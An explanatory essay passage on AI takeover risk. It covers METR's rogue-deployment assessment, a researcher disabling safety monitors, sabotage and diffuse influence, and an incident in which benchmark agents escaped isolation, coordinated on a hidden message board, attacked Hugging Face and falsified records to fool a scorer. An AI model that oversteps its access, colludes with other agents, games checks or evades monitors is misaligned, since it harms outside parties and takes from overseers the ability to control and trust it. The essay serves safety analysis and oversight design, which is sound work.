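METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and other evidence. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

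The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or make it look finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors can often read an AI's equivalent of those notes, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks.

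METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. So the reassuring part of the conclusion still depended on the limits of the agents' capabilities, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

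The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could redact their private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its use, which would have let a company hide a serious problem. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Indirect undermining

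An AI can make a later takeover easier without starting a rogue deployment. METR calls this indirect undermining and left it out of the assessment. It ranges from sabotage to diffuse influence on opinion. For example, an agent might do bad work on purpose when a company asks it to help with safety research, or chatbots might make millions of people slightly more willing to trust AI with important decisions.

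Sabotage has a culprit and affects particular pieces of work, so investigators can look for both. In 2025, Anthropic assessed this kind of risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Diffuse influence is much harder to find. Suppose chatbots talk to 50 million voters about an election and change one vote in a thousand. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close election, but the other 99.9% of voters would vote as they had intended, and the conversations that changed votes might look like ordinary political discussions. Investigators might also find no plan to influence anyone, because a chatbot could have picked up a slight bias in training.

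Rogue deployments are easier to study, because investigators can ask whether one exists and whether the company could shut it down. But a company could have no rogue deployments and still have agents that quietly undermine its safety work while doing their assigned jobs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An example of such a risk occurred at OpenAI two months after METR published its assessment. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the code.

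Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared service for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, by 13 July agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

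Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the code. They seem to have wanted data on Hugging Face to help them understand and fool the scorer, rather than to find the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so they could have submitted the codes at the start and passed.

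About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using such a board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board by the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

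OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight.

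### What a capability threshold could have caught

OpenAI was right to track hacking. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in this category but not Critical, because in tests the model could find security flaws but OpenAI had not seen it carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level.

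The attack doesn't show whether that was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, because another model did most of the work. The attack also involved hundreds of agents at once, and METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. An accurate test of one agent could therefore still underestimate what 700 of them could do together.

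| Part of the attack | How OpenAI tracked it beforehand | What could have revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at hacking | Capability threshold | Capability tests |
| Cooperation between agents on separate tasks | No threshold | Monitoring of reasoning and messages |
| Falsifying records | Related research category, without a threshold | Monitoring of reasoning and independent records |
| Reaching the internet | Network restrictions | Network monitoring |

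OpenAI's rules for the High level also applied at the wrong time. They required safeguards against misuse before a release, but OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. Its agents did their damage during the kind of test companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI knew the model could cooperate because it had trained it to, but it hadn't expected agents to cooperate without permission across unrelated tasks. Some risked failing their own task to take part in experiments whose results might help the group. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. That trend could have served as a warning before July if anyone had been measuring it.

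Concealment matters even more for takeover, since all seven of the AI takeover scenarios compared earlier seemed to require covert planning. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, although it couldn't rule out subtler ones. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and they discussed this openly in reasoning that people could read. So the attack shows that agents will falsify records when they expect it to improve their score, but it is much weaker evidence that they would conspire against humans.

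### A warning shot or a security failure

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the attack a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. Six months earlier, most known cases of cheating involved single agents doing things like editing the tests they had to pass. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from those cases to a full takeover. Another similar jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which is the first step in her takeover sequence. She also thinks these agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people.

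Her "more than halfway" is a personal impression, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents were pursuing a better test score, which is very different from wanting to run a company. But the attack counters one common reason for doubt, because hundreds of agents, with no person directing them, cooperated for days, broke into another company and recognised that this was outside their task.

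Other experts mainly see a badly run test. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and then described the result as proof of how powerful its models were. Klonick fears that this story will lead Congress to require kill switches when it should require incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* call the attack loud and reliant on old techniques.

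Much of what OpenAI published a month after Klonick's article supports this view. The agents shared login details for an internet-connected service, nobody was monitoring their reasoning, and staff had let an earlier test continue after an alert. But Klonick's claim that "someone left the door open" is only partly true, because the agents also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws.

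The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a different objection. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an action. A model that has read many stories about rebellious machines may simply write as though it were in one. (He first described the agents as a few programs that had each split a task into parts, then corrected this after reading METR's report more closely.)

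That is a good reason not to take dramatic quotations at face value, but the agents' actions also support METR's account of their motive. They kept working for days after they had the correct codes, which makes sense if they were worried about the scorer but very little sense if they only wanted answers. Written reasoning can also be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain an agent's behavior, as long as it tends to look different before an attack.

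METR's evidence has a weakness that Newport doesn't mention. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators.

The agents got out because of security failures, and their training helps to explain why they tried. Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack, so Klonick and Khlaaf are right that it is the most urgent fix. Cotra is right that a company shouldn't rely on isolation alone when its agents keep looking for ways around it. Both readings support measures other than capability thresholds, since Klonick's implies closer control of what agents can reach and Cotra's implies closer attention to what they do.

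### What access and conduct add

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. This is some of the best evidence for watching conduct, because behaviour changed with the agents' circumstances in a way that a test of the model's maximum hacking ability wouldn't predict.

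Before an agent starts work, a company can list the accounts, services and networks it can use, without guessing what the agent might plan. But such a list can miss indirect routes. The service in the July attack was supposed to let agents only install software, yet they used it to reach the internet and to talk to each other. A useful list therefore also has to include what each service can reach and which other agents use it.

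Monitoring conduct can catch routes to takeover that nobody has listed. A monitor can recognise that attacking Hugging Face isn't part of an agent's task without knowing why the agent is doing it. This partly answers the objection that a clever AI will find a route no one has thought of, although a superintelligence might take steps that looked harmless to any monitor. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a harder case, because the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so there is no earlier bad conduct to detect. Limits on access would still help by delaying the point at which it could win.

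Monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason in words that people can follow. If developers adopt designs that don't need written reasoning, or training teaches models to disguise it, monitors will lose much of their best evidence.

Capability thresholds still help companies decide which models to watch. OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Without some threshold, a company would have to monitor every small model as closely as its most dangerous one, or decide case by case.

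Someone also has to act on what the monitors find. After the alert of 27 June, staff discovered that agents were using a message board, but the test continued. The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale of warning levels for loss of control, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the Hugging Face attack as the first documented indication. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. Companies could attach required responses to levels like these, as they already do for capabilities. For example, if agents communicated without authorisation, staff could be required to stop the test until someone outside the team approved restarting it.

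### When every system behaves

Monitoring access would give some warning of gradual disempowerment, because a bank that lets AI approve loans without review has changed the AI's permissions. But the records would be spread across thousands of organisations. Each would have made the change deliberately, so no security team would receive an alert, and a single bank's records would look like an ordinary decision to save money.

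Monitoring conduct would add much less. In the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose their influence even if every AI system does what it is told, so there may be no misconduct to find. In METR's terms, the AI systems have the means and people give them the opportunity, but no system needs a motive to take power.
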